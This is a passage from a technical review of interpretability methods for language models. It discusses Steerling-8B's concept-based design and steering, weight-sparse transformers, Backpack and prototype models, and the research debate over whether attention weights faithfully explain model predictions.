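The evidence for this conclusion is encouraging but limited. The concept module makes up about 89% of the smallest model and only 4% of Steerling-8B. Its larger share handicaps the small models and makes the improvement with scale look steeper, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. The compute budgets they list differ by a factor of only about 50, from $6\times10^{18}$ to $3.1\times10^{20}$ operations, although they describe their experiments as covering three orders of magnitude. The budgets for models with and without concepts overlap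 only between $10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$ operations.

Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these budgets. Its loss was 2.72, close to the 2.61 that one fit to the smaller models predicted. This suggests that nothing went badly wrong at the larger scale. Measuring directly how much the interpretable design hurts performance would require an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data with the same compute.

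### How Guide Labs measured interpretability

The claim that interpretability improves with capability rests on four measures. The values below are from the end of the second training stage:

| Measure | Question it addresses | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Do the activations match the Atlas labels? | 0.002 (lower is better) |
| Independence loss | Do named and discovered concepts carry overlapping information? | 1.55 (lower is better) |
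| Concept contribution | How much of the logit comes from both kinds of concept? | 0.876 out of 1 |
| Concept alignment | Do the tokens that a concept favours fit its name? | 3.77 out of 5 |

All four measures improved with compute in the smaller models. The pattern was less consistent during Steerling's own training. The alignment score peaked near 4 in the first third of the first stage and then declined, while the independence loss rose sharply in the last third. Instruction training later raised the independence loss from 1.55 to 2.86, although contribution and alignment improved slightly.

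Guide Labs built the model, chose the measures and ran the tests, and a language model judged the alignment scores. The concept loss is also hard to interpret, because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage, which makes a low loss easy to achieve. If a typical passage had ten concepts, a model that gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.003. The release announcement reports a more useful figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting named concepts in new text.

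Concept contribution compares the absolute sizes of the three parts of a logit. It counts named and discovered concepts together, although discovered concepts make up three quarters of the total. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* identifies what a discovered concept represents by checking which words its vector makes more likely. This is a post-hoc explanation of part of a model that is supposed to be interpretable by construction.

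### Do the concepts explain the decision?

Changing a concept's activation in Steerling-8B changes the logits by a known amount, so the concepts have a causal effect on the model's decisions. A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objected that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even without such an effect. That objection is wrong in its strongest form, but two weaker versions are harder to dismiss. The residual part may determine which token the model picks, or a concept's vector may represent something other than what its name describes.

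A high concept contribution does not rule out the first possibility. To continue the earlier example, suppose the model is choosing between "ballots" and "votes":

| Part of the logit | "ballots" | "votes" |
|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Discovered concepts | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Residual | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Total | 7.3 | 6.8 |

Concepts supply 89% of the logit for "ballots", roughly Steerling's average. Yet without the residual, "votes" would win by 6.7 to 6.5.

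Guide Labs tested this more directly by erasing the residual from the trained model, and reported only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is good evidence that the residual rarely determines the answer on those tasks, but it doesn't show how much the named concepts contribute compared with the discovered ones. Removing the discovered concepts as well would show how the model performs with only the named ones.

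Madsen and colleagues also trained small models without a residual. These had a clearly higher loss and scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, compared with 36% for models with a residual. Guessing gives 25%, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the models' advantage over guessing. Concept contribution was 1.0 in these models only because nothing else was left to contribute. The researchers kept the residual in Steerling because removing it reduced capability too much.

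A concept's name can also be an incomplete description of what its vector does. When Guide Labs subtracted the contribution of "academic and commercial publishing" from the logits, words about publishing became less likely, as intended. But unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because the vector had been lowering their logits. The company now subtracts only the positive contributions when it suppresses a concept. This produces better text, but the original vector still affects words unrelated to its name.

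### Steering

Steering tests whether a concept can control what the model writes. The software adds a concept's vector to the hidden states in several layers while the model generates text. Madsen and colleagues tried this with 72 random concepts and had a language model rate each text from 0 to 2, once for how strongly it expressed the concept and once for quality. The third column combines the two averages in a way that penalises a low score on either:

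| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering after the first training stage | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering after the second training stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The first three rows are for the model from the first stage. Steering clearly works, though it produced worse text than prompting did. The judge was the same version of Mistral Small that wrote the original tags for Atlas, so its judgments about concepts may match the training labels better than a person's would.

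For about a third of the concepts, injecting the model's own vector for the concept after the first stage left its activation near zero, however strong the injection. Guide Labs then added short training phases that rewarded the model for activating an injected concept and for choosing words associated with it. Steering improved, but partly because the model had been trained directly for the test, so the improvement is weak evidence that the earlier layers had used the concept to reach the model's decisions.

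Steering also changes many layers at once, so it doesn't test the exact sum at the end of the model. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single vector that steered a common language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. He also found two vectors that each worked for one task but together steered the model towards an unrelated one. These experiments did not involve Steerling, but they show that a vector's effect at one strength doesn't always predict how later layers will respond to it at another strength or in combination with another vector.

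Researchers outside Guide Labs have tested whether such interventions can fix mistakes. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) replaced concept activations in Steerling-8B and tried other methods on Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model. It concludes overall that these methods cannot correct the models' errors, even when the internal representations contain nearly perfect information. The paper describes all of Steerling's concepts as medical, but they cover a wide range of subjects.

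Madsen and colleagues' guarantee for Steerling covers only particular questions, such as how much a concept adds to a logit. They don't claim that every part of the model is understandable, and the 32 layers that produce the hidden state are as opaque as those of other transformers. The word "trace" also overstates the link to training data, because the software finds passages similar to the output without testing whether they influenced it.

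### Weight-sparse transformers

Another approach is to make the layers themselves readable. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every neuron connects to every neuron in neighbouring layers, so a single calculation can involve thousands of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in which most weights are exactly zero. After every training update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero in the sparsest models.

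The models learned to predict Python code, and the researchers studied 20 simple tasks. One was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit, meaning a set of internal units and their connections, that could still do the task to a fixed standard. The algorithm erased every unit outside the circuit by replacing its activation with its average value, which showed that the circuit was sufficient for the task. The researchers also erased only the circuit, which showed that the model needed it.

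The circuit for quotation marks is short enough to describe in full:

1. Two neurons in the first layer read the opening mark. One detects any quotation mark, and the other distinguishes single from double.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the current position.
3. The output layer uses the copied signal to choose the matching mark.

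Understanding a circuit can also show when it will fail. One model tracked how deeply brackets were nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that long inputs would make the model underestimate the depth, and they were able to cause errors this way.

On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits for the same tasks in dense models with the same loss. This supports the claim that sparse training makes calculations easier to isolate, at least for simple tasks. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because current chips process scattered zeros inefficiently. It was also hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

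Using a sparse model to explain a dense one might avoid this drawback. The OpenAI researchers trained the two together and learned linear maps between their hidden states, so that they could locate the sparse model's features in the dense one. They describe the results as preliminary. Such a map would also be a post-hoc explanation of the dense model, and would need its own tests of faithfulness.

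### Backpacks and prototypes

Smaller experiments have tried to make the last step of a language model readable in other ways. Backpack language models, which Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues introduced in 2023, store several "sense vectors" for each word in the vocabulary. These vectors never change with the context. A transformer reads the context and calculates a non-negative weight for every sense of every word so far, and the model predicts the next word from the weighted sum:

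$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \sum_{\ell} \alpha_{ij\ell}\, s_\ell(x_j)$$

Here $s_\ell(x_j)$ is sense $\ell$ of the word $x_j$, and $\alpha_{ij\ell}$ is its weight at position $i$. Because each sense is the same in every context, a user can list the words it makes more likely and only needs to edit it once. For example, the researchers found a sense of "nurse" that favoured "she" over "he", and reduced the model's gender bias by weakening that sense.

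A Backpack with 170 million parameters matched the loss of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million, so the readable structure required a larger model. Only part of the calculation is readable, because an ordinary transformer computes the weight given to each sense. Gao and colleagues add that a sum of fixed senses may be too restrictive when a phrase's meaning depends on how its words interact.

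PRISM, which Ley and colleagues introduced in 2026, applies prototypes to language. It builds each prediction from a small number of learned prototypes with non-negative weights, and ties each prototype to a group of similar training examples. A user can then find training data related to a prediction without a separate method. Madsen and colleagues report that this lookup is about 500 times faster than estimating the influence of individual training examples and uses the same amount of memory. They also note that PRISM is much smaller than Steerling. As with image prototypes, a reader still has to work out which feature the matching examples share.

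Prototypes can also replace self-attention. *Prototype Transformer* introduces a left-to-right model in which learned prototypes act as shared channels, collecting information from the text over short or long distances and passing it on. Without any concept labels, some prototypes came to represent nameable concepts such as "woman", and editing them changed the model's behaviour in targeted ways. The model performed well on text generation and on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. However, because the prototypes develop without labels, someone still has to identify their meanings afterwards, as with Steerling's discovered concepts.

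### Readable neurons in ordinary models

The case for these designs depends partly on how hard ordinary models are to interpret. Many researchers had concluded that single neurons are a poor unit of explanation because they respond to unrelated things. This was a reason to train sparse autoencoders on already trained models, or to build models whose parts are easier to interpret. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the problem is smaller than they thought.

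In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an ordinary language model with 35 billion parameters. They traced what activated each neuron in the model's feed-forward networks and how later parts of the model used that neuron's output.

They removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the role they played. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others, but some had several unrelated roles.

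Next, the researchers had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Another model was 95% accurate at using the descriptions to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text. This is a fairly easy test, since random text usually has a different subject. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, where 100% is the most that such a replacement could undo. The descriptions also helped a model write new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

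*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026) similarly found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If ordinary neurons are this readable, a developer has less reason to accept a weaker model, or use 100 times as much compute, to get understandable parts.

However, the descriptions are still post-hoc explanations, and researchers have to test their accuracy neuron by neuron. An output can also depend on many neurons at once, so someone who understands each neuron may still be unable to follow the whole calculation. Weight-sparse training still has an advantage here because it produces complete circuits that a person can check, although so far only for simple tasks in small models.

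## Why are attention weights read as explanations?

Most neural language models already compute attention weights, so a developer can read them without changing the architecture or training a second model. Researchers have done this since attention first appeared in machine translation, later using the weights to explain image captions, medical predictions and review sentiment. *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM* (2026) still presents its attention layer as an aid to interpretability.

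### Translation and image captioning

Early translation networks compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-size vector and did badly on long sentences. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) described a network that computes a new weighted average of the source vectors for each word it produces. On an English-to-French test, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8.

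The weights form a table with a row for each target word and a column for each source word. Bahdanau and colleagues interpreted each weight as the probability that the target word is a translation of the source word. When the network translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it aligned "zone" with "Area", then "économique" with "Economic" and "européenne" with "European". For the article in "l'homme", it gave weight to both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun.

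This interpretation was convincing because anyone who knows both languages can check it. But the evidence was four sample sentences, and it showed only that the weights agreed with human intuition. Each source vector also carries information about the whole sentence, especially the words around its own position, so a large weight on "Area" applies to a vector that partly represents the neighbouring words.

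*Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) applied the same method to photographs. Its network divided an image into a 14 × 14 grid and computed a weight for each cell every time it wrote a word of the caption. The researchers enlarged and blurred these weights, laid them over the photograph, and described the result as "an extra layer of interpretability". For example, when the network wrongly wrote "A woman holding a clock in her hand", a reader could see which area had the most weight for the word "clock". The maps partly reflect a design choice, because training encouraged the network to spread its attention evenly over the image by the end of the caption.

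### RETAIN

In medicine, *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) presented an attention model as about as easy to interpret as traditional models. The model predicts heart failure from the diagnoses, medications and procedures recorded at a patient's earlier visits. The researchers used records of 3,884 patients who developed heart failure and 28,903 who did not. RETAIN and an ordinary recurrent network both had an AUC of 0.871, compared with 0.790 for logistic regression on counts of medical codes.

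An ordinary recurrent network mixes information from different visits in its hidden states. RETAIN keeps the visits separate by turning each one into a vector $v_j$ with a linear step. Two recurrent networks then read these vectors from the latest visit to the earliest. One computes an attention weight $\alpha_j$ for each visit, and the other computes a vector $\beta_j$, with a number between −1 and 1 for every coordinate of $v_j$. The model adds up the weighted visits and applies a linear output step, so the contribution of medical code $k$ at visit $j$ is exactly

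$$\omega_{jk} = \alpha_j\, w \cdot (\beta_j \odot e_k)\, x_{jk}$$

Here $x_{jk}$ is 1 if the code appears at that visit and 0 otherwise, $e_k$ is the code's learned vector, $w$ holds the output weights, and $\odot$ multiplies matching coordinates. This contribution can be positive or negative. Choi and colleagues note that $\alpha_j$ alone shows which visit was influential "but not why".

They illustrated this with a patient who had skin problems at first and later developed an irregular heartbeat, valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries. The skin codes contributed little to the predicted risk of 24.7%, and the recent heart codes contributed most. When the researchers added two heart medications to the record, the medications contributed negatively and the predicted risk fell to 21.7%.

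The contributions of valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit also fell, although those codes had not changed. In this formula, that can happen only if the medications changed $\alpha_j$ or $\beta_j$. So although RETAIN's contributions add up exactly for a given record, they don't show a doctor how the risk would change if the record were different. The two recurrent networks that compute the weights are also as hard to interpret as any other recurrent networks.

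### Heads that follow grammar

Transformers provided a different kind of evidence. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) studied the 144 attention heads of BERT, a transformer that learned to fill in missing words and to judge whether one passage follows another. For each word in a collection of newspaper text, they recorded which other word received the most weight from a head. They then compared these pairs with grammatical annotations, and with a simple rule that always picks the word a fixed distance away:

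| Relation | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Possessive and its noun | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Subject and its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Another head often linked a mention of a person or thing to an earlier mention of the same one. It was right 65% of the time, close to the 69% that a system with hand-written rules achieved.

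These results are striking because BERT's training included no grammatical labels. No single head captured grammar as a whole, but a classifier that combined the weights of all the heads with information about the words found the correct grammatical parent for 77% of words. The weights clearly contain information about sentence structure, but the experiments show only which words a head connects, not whether a particular prediction depends on that connection.

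### The argument for attention

An attention weight is a number the network uses to compute its output. A post-hoc method such as LIME instead estimates importance by removing random sets of words from a text, running the model on each altered copy and fitting a linear model to the results. The estimate depends on which copies it generates. Attention weights require no such estimate, and they come from the same run that produces the output. They meet Gao and colleagues' criterion of being on the computational path to the output, as do the lines of a points table.

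Attention weights are easy to display, because software can shade each word by its weight. Clark and colleagues called attention "naturally interpretable" because a weight has a clear meaning, namely how much a word counts when the network computes the next vector.

This is a good argument that attention weights faithfully describe one step of the calculation. To explain the output, a reader also needs to know what the weights multiply and what happens to the result.

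### When an exact reading exists

In one simple design, a reader can trace the output exactly to individual words. The attention layer works directly on word embeddings, which are vectors that represent each word regardless of its context, and a linear step produces the logit. If $h_t$ is the embedding of word $t$, the logit is a weighted sum of the words' scores, $\theta \cdot h_t$:

$$\text{logit} = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t) + b$$

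The recurrent classifier described earlier has the same formula, which *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (2021) also uses. But in the recurrent classifier, $h_t$ contains information from other words, so the formula divides the logit exactly among positions but not among words.

Suppose a classifier drops common words from the review "The film is charming but dull", and a positive logit means a favourable review. With $b = 0$, its calculation might be:

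| Word | Attention weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| charming | 0.2 | 3 | 0.60 |
| dull | 0.1 | −4 | −0.40 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.27 |

The logit of 0.27 corresponds to a 57% probability that the review is favourable. "Film" has the largest attention weight but the smallest contribution, while "dull" has the smallest weight and a much larger contribution in the opposite direction. A heatmap of the weights would highlight "film" and would not show that "charming" and "dull" have opposite effects on the prediction.

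Softmax makes every attention weight positive, so a weight can't show whether a contribution is positive or negative. It also carries no information about the content of the vector it multiplies. If we reversed the sign of $\theta$, every contribution would change sign and the prediction would become unfavourable, but the attention weights would stay the same. A classifier that chooses among five star ratings has a separate $\theta$ for each rating but only one set of attention weights, so all five ratings would have the same heatmap, much like Rudin's nearly identical heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

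Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, compared attention weights with post-hoc explanations for a one-layer classifier with several attention heads. In one review, both attention and LIME treated "questionable" as important, but only LIME and a gradient-based method showed that it counted against a positive rating. Attention ranked "popular" highest, but none of the other methods did. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods can provide more useful explanations than attention weights because they account for what the model's later steps do with each word.

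A heavily weighted word can still matter when its own contribution is small, because it takes weight away from other words. If we delete "film", softmax divides its share between the other two, whose weights become 0.67 and 0.33. The logit rises from 0.27 to 0.67, although "film" had a positive contribution. In general, if $s_t$ is the word's score, $f$ is the logit and $b = 0$, deleting word $t$ reduces the logit by

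$$f - f_{\setminus t} = \frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,(s_t - f)$$

A larger attention weight increases the effect of deleting a word, but whether the logit rises or falls depends on whether the word's score is below or above it. Even in this simple model, then, a word's contribution to the sum and the result of an erasure test measure different things.

The numbers in the example are invented, and training usually gives more weight to informative words. Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) studied this design mathematically in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, assuming that each text contains exactly one word that reveals its label and that all other words are equally common in both classes. They proved that if the direction of the learned attention vector settles during training, no other word in the text receives more weight than the revealing word, although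 uninformative words can tie with it unless further conditions hold.

Experiments on film and business reviews produced a similar pattern without the one-word assumption. Words more strongly associated with either label had higher attention scores, while a word's output score also showed which label it favoured. This supports using attention to find relevant words in simple classifiers, but not to tell which label those words favour. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only how often words occur with each label, not how words affect one another.

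### Testing the sign

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often attention's missing sign misleads readers. Their test removes the input part with the largest explanation score and records how the model's confidence in its original prediction changes. A violation occurs when the score has the wrong sign, for example when it is positive but removing the part raises the model's confidence. Since attention weights are always positive, attention fails the test whenever removing the most attended part makes the model more confident. They tested nine explanation methods on eight architectures and averaged the results over three ways of removing a word or image region.

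They also multiplied each attention weight by its gradient, which measures how a small increase in that weight would affect the output. To see why this helped, they tried the gradient's sign and its size separately:

| Explanation score | Yelp reviews | AG News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
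| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

A reader who took the most attended part as support for the prediction would have been wrong in roughly a third of cases, compared with about half if the direction of the effect were random. For example, one Yelp review contained both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model predicted a negative review, but a reader going by the attention weights would have taken both phrases as support for that prediction.

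Liu and colleagues emphasise the importance of the sign, but in their table the size of the gradient reduced violations at least as much. Because the size is never negative, it must have done so by moving a different word or region to the top of the ranking. The raw weights therefore often highlighted a part with little positive influence, as well as failing to show the direction of that influence.

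One limit of the test is that removing a word can create an unnatural input, which is why the researchers removed words in several ways. Another is that deletion redistributes attention, so "film" in the invented review would count as a violation despite its small positive contribution.

### What people think of attention maps

People can find an attention map convincing even when it gives them the wrong idea of how the model works. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) trained a recurrent network to predict how one person or group in a news sentence feels about another, or about an event. In a second version, they also trained the attention weights to match words that annotators had marked as evidence. They showed crowd workers the attention maps of both versions for sentences that both had classified correctly.

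The workers judged the ordinary maps sensible 87.9% of the time and the trained maps 93.3%. To test faithfulness, the researchers masked each word in turn and found the one whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. Someone searching the trained map from the highest weight down would have to check about 17 words on average to find it. The words ranked above it held 69% of the total attention, compared with about 50% for a random ranking. The maps that people preferred were therefore worse than chance at locating the model's most influential word.

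This measure considers only one word, so it could underrate a map when the model relies on several. Training attention on human evidence did help on a second dataset, where annotators had usually marked only one or two words. There it reduced the search from about eight words to two. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the longer passages marked in the news data included words the model did not need.

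People may also be more lenient when they judge a finished attention map than when they mark the evidence themselves. Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot (2025), in *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*, compared attention with words that annotators had highlighted to explain why one sentence follows from another. The weights matched these highlights only loosely and often favoured unimportant words. A simple rule based on similar meanings in the two sentences matched the highlights reasonably well.

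But attention can match human highlights poorly and still be faithful. In this dataset, words about animals and the outdoors are much more common when the second sentence follows from the first, so a network can partly predict the answer from the topic. An attention map that correctly showed the network using this shortcut would look wrong to most readers.

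## Does changing the attention weights change the prediction?

Readers' opinions of an attention map can show only whether it is plausible. In 2019, several research groups tested whether attention is faithful by altering the weights in trained networks and measuring how the predictions changed. Most of these networks were recurrent classifiers with one attention weight $\alpha_i$ for each hidden state $h_i$.

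In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) questioned the assumption behind most attention maps, that the words with the most weight are responsible for the output. They reasoned that if this were true, attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and a very different set of weights should produce a different prediction.

One of Jain and Wallace's examples is a film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". The network gave the review a 1% probability of being favourable, and its attention map highlighted "waste". They then found another set of attention weights that highlighted "was" and left the probability at 1%. They argued that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

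### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace trained networks for seven classification tasks, including judging film reviews, telling hockey posts from baseball posts, and recognising diabetes from hospital discharge notes. They also trained networks for question answering and for SNLI, a task in which the network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads text in both directions. For comparison, they trained a simple averaging model, which processes each word separately before attention combines the results.

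For every text, they ranked the words by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others, one based on input gradients and one on leave-one-out. Both measures ignored the direction of a word's effect, so attention's missing sign could not cause disagreement. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

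A $\tau$ of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. If there are no ties, a $\tau$ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on the order of 70% of word pairs, and 0.1 means 55%. The ranges below cover the averages for the different classes in each task:

| Task | BiLSTM, attention and gradients | BiLSTM, attention and leave-one-out | Averaging model, attention and gradients |
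|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The averaging model is a useful control because each word affects the weighted sum only through its own vector, so a larger attention weight directly increases the word's gradient. Jain and Wallace suspect that agreement is weaker in the BiLSTM because each hidden state can contain information from the whole text, while the heatmap shows that state's weight on a single word.

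Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the arbitrary order of the many irrelevant words in a long text can lower Kendall's $\tau$, even if two measures agree on the few words that matter. But the same noise should also affect the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was much higher except on SNLI. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, although attention might still agree with the other measures about the top few words.

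Low agreement also doesn't show which measure is wrong, because gradients and leave-one-out have their own limits. Jain and Wallace treat neither as the truth, and they admit that nobody knows how high the correlation should be for a faithful explanation.

### Shuffling and replacing the weights

In a more direct test, Jain and Wallace randomly reassigned each text's attention weights among its words. They left the hidden states unchanged, computed the new prediction, and repeated this 100 times for each text. For the "waste of time" review, the median change in the predicted probability was 0.006. Many other predictions also barely changed, even when a single word originally had most of the attention weight.

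They then searched for the most different weights $\tilde{\alpha}$ that would leave the prediction almost the same:

$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}}\; \text{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}) - \hat{y}(\alpha)| \le \epsilon$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted probability, and the tolerance $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification. For question answering, the comparison covered the probabilities of all possible answers, and the tolerance was 0.05. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two sets of weights differ. It is 0 when they are identical and about 0.69 when no word has weight in both. The search often found weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to this maximum.

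Diabetes was an exception. When a network predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search rarely found very different weights that preserved it. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in the notes almost settle the diagnosis, so moving attention away from them removes the evidence. For patients without diabetes, the search easily found very different weights that preserved the prediction, which makes sense because no particular word in a patient's notes shows that diabetes is absent.

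Jain and Wallace concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations and that nobody should present it as if it did.

### Removing the most attended parts

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test. They asked only whether the attention weights correctly rank by importance the hidden states that enter the attention layer, regardless of which words those states represent.

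Erasing a state meant setting its weight $\alpha_i$ to zero and dividing the other weights by $1-\alpha_i$ so that they again summed to one. Without this second step, called renormalising, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero. The final layer would then receive vectors unlike those it was trained on, and the prediction might change for that reason alone.

Serrano and Smith used a topic classification task with ten classes and three review-rating tasks with five or ten classes. Some of their networks first combined the words of each sentence and then computed attention over the sentences. In these networks, removing the most attended sentence usually changed the output more than removing a random one, but it changed the predicted class for only about 9% of topic questions, 14% of IMDB reviews, and 10% of Amazon and Yelp reviews. These percentages are surprisingly low given that most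 of the texts had ten sentences or fewer.

Redundancy could explain part of this result. If three sentences in a question all mention football, the network can still recognise the topic after losing one of them. Serrano and Smith therefore removed several states in a row, starting with the most attended, until the predicted class changed. They repeated this with three other rankings:

- a random order
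- the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight
- that gradient multiplied by the attention weight

The attention ranking usually needed fewer removals than a random order, but often many more than the gradient ranking. In 10 of the 16 networks with an encoder that mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did.

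This shows that attention often fails to find a short list of states that the decision depends on. But the test favours gradients in one respect. Attention weights have no sign, so a heavily weighted state may support another class, and removing it would strengthen the original decision. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that someone could define importance as influence towards any class.

In 14 of the 24 networks, removing the state ranked highest by attention changed more decisions than removing the state ranked highest by gradient. The gradient ranking's advantage therefore came mainly from texts where changing the decision required removing several states.

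The number of states that had to be removed to change a decision depended heavily on the type of encoder. When attention covered all the words in a text, networks with a recurrent encoder often changed their decision only after most of the states were removed. Networks with a convolutional encoder, which mixed each word only with its close neighbours, needed fewer removals. Networks with no encoder needed far fewer still, and in these networks attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. This supports Jain and Wallace's explanation, since a recurrent encoder can spread the information from one word across many states.

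### Two objections to the replacement test

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) accepts the evidence that attention correlates poorly with other measures, but raises two objections to the experiments that replaced the weights.

They argued that attention weights depend on the rest of the network. A network computes them from its hidden states, using parameters learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Jain and Wallace had themselves noted that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the replacement weights.

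The other objection is that a prediction can have more than one explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter described attention as *an* explanation rather than *the* explanation, so finding a second set of weights that gives the same prediction does not prove the first set false. They also pointed out that such alternatives are easy to find when a network combines the numbers for a long text into a single yes-or-no prediction.

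The formula for the recurrent classifier shows why it is easy to find different weights that give nearly the same prediction. With the hidden states fixed, each state has a constant score $\theta \cdot h_i$, and the logit is the weighted average of these scores plus $b$. An IMDB review has 179 words on average, each with its own weight, and many sets of 179 weights are non-negative, sum to one and give nearly the same logit. If the encoder has spread the evidence evenly across the hidden states, almost any weights meet these conditions. For example, if all the scores lie between 1.9 and 2.1 and $b = 0$, every possible set of weights gives a probability between 87% and 89%.

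The tolerance of 0.01 also allows large changes in the logit when a network is confident. If the original prediction is 1%, any new prediction between 0 and 2% counts as unchanged, and so does any logit below about −3.9.

A prediction can also be insensitive to the weights even when they accurately describe the influence of the inputs. Suppose a course grade is 70% exam and 30% essay, and a student scores 80 on both. Swapping the two percentages leaves the grade at 80. But ten more marks on the exam would raise the grade by 7, while ten more on the essay would raise it by 3, as the original percentages indicate. The shuffling test changes only the weights, so it doesn't measure how the prediction responds to changes in the inputs.

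Still, the student's example doesn't justify the usual reading of an attention map. It would be misleading to say the grade is 80 because of the exam, since the essay alone would have given the same result. In a recurrent network, the weights are an even poorer guide to the effect of changing a word, because the change can alter many hidden states and the weights themselves.

Jain replied to the objections in a blog post, which *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023) later summarised. He agreed that several valid causes may exist, but asked whether attention shows which one the model used. He also agreed that the attention layer as a whole matters more than its weights for one text, but asked why researchers then present heatmaps of a handful of examples.

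These replies are convincing against anyone who presents a heatmap as a faithful account of a decision, but less so if the heatmap only has to be plausible. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that it doesn't matter whether a plausible explanation is unique, and that researchers should ask people to judge such explanations.

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten went further than Jain and Wallace. In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, they drew on the philosophy of science to argue that attention layers over text cannot provide causal explanations. The experiments do not establish a claim this general, because changing the weights did change many of the diabetes predictions.

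### Testing whether a task needs attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and applied them to the same classification data. In the simplest, they retrained each network with uniform attention, giving every word in a text the same weight. They compared the networks by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right.

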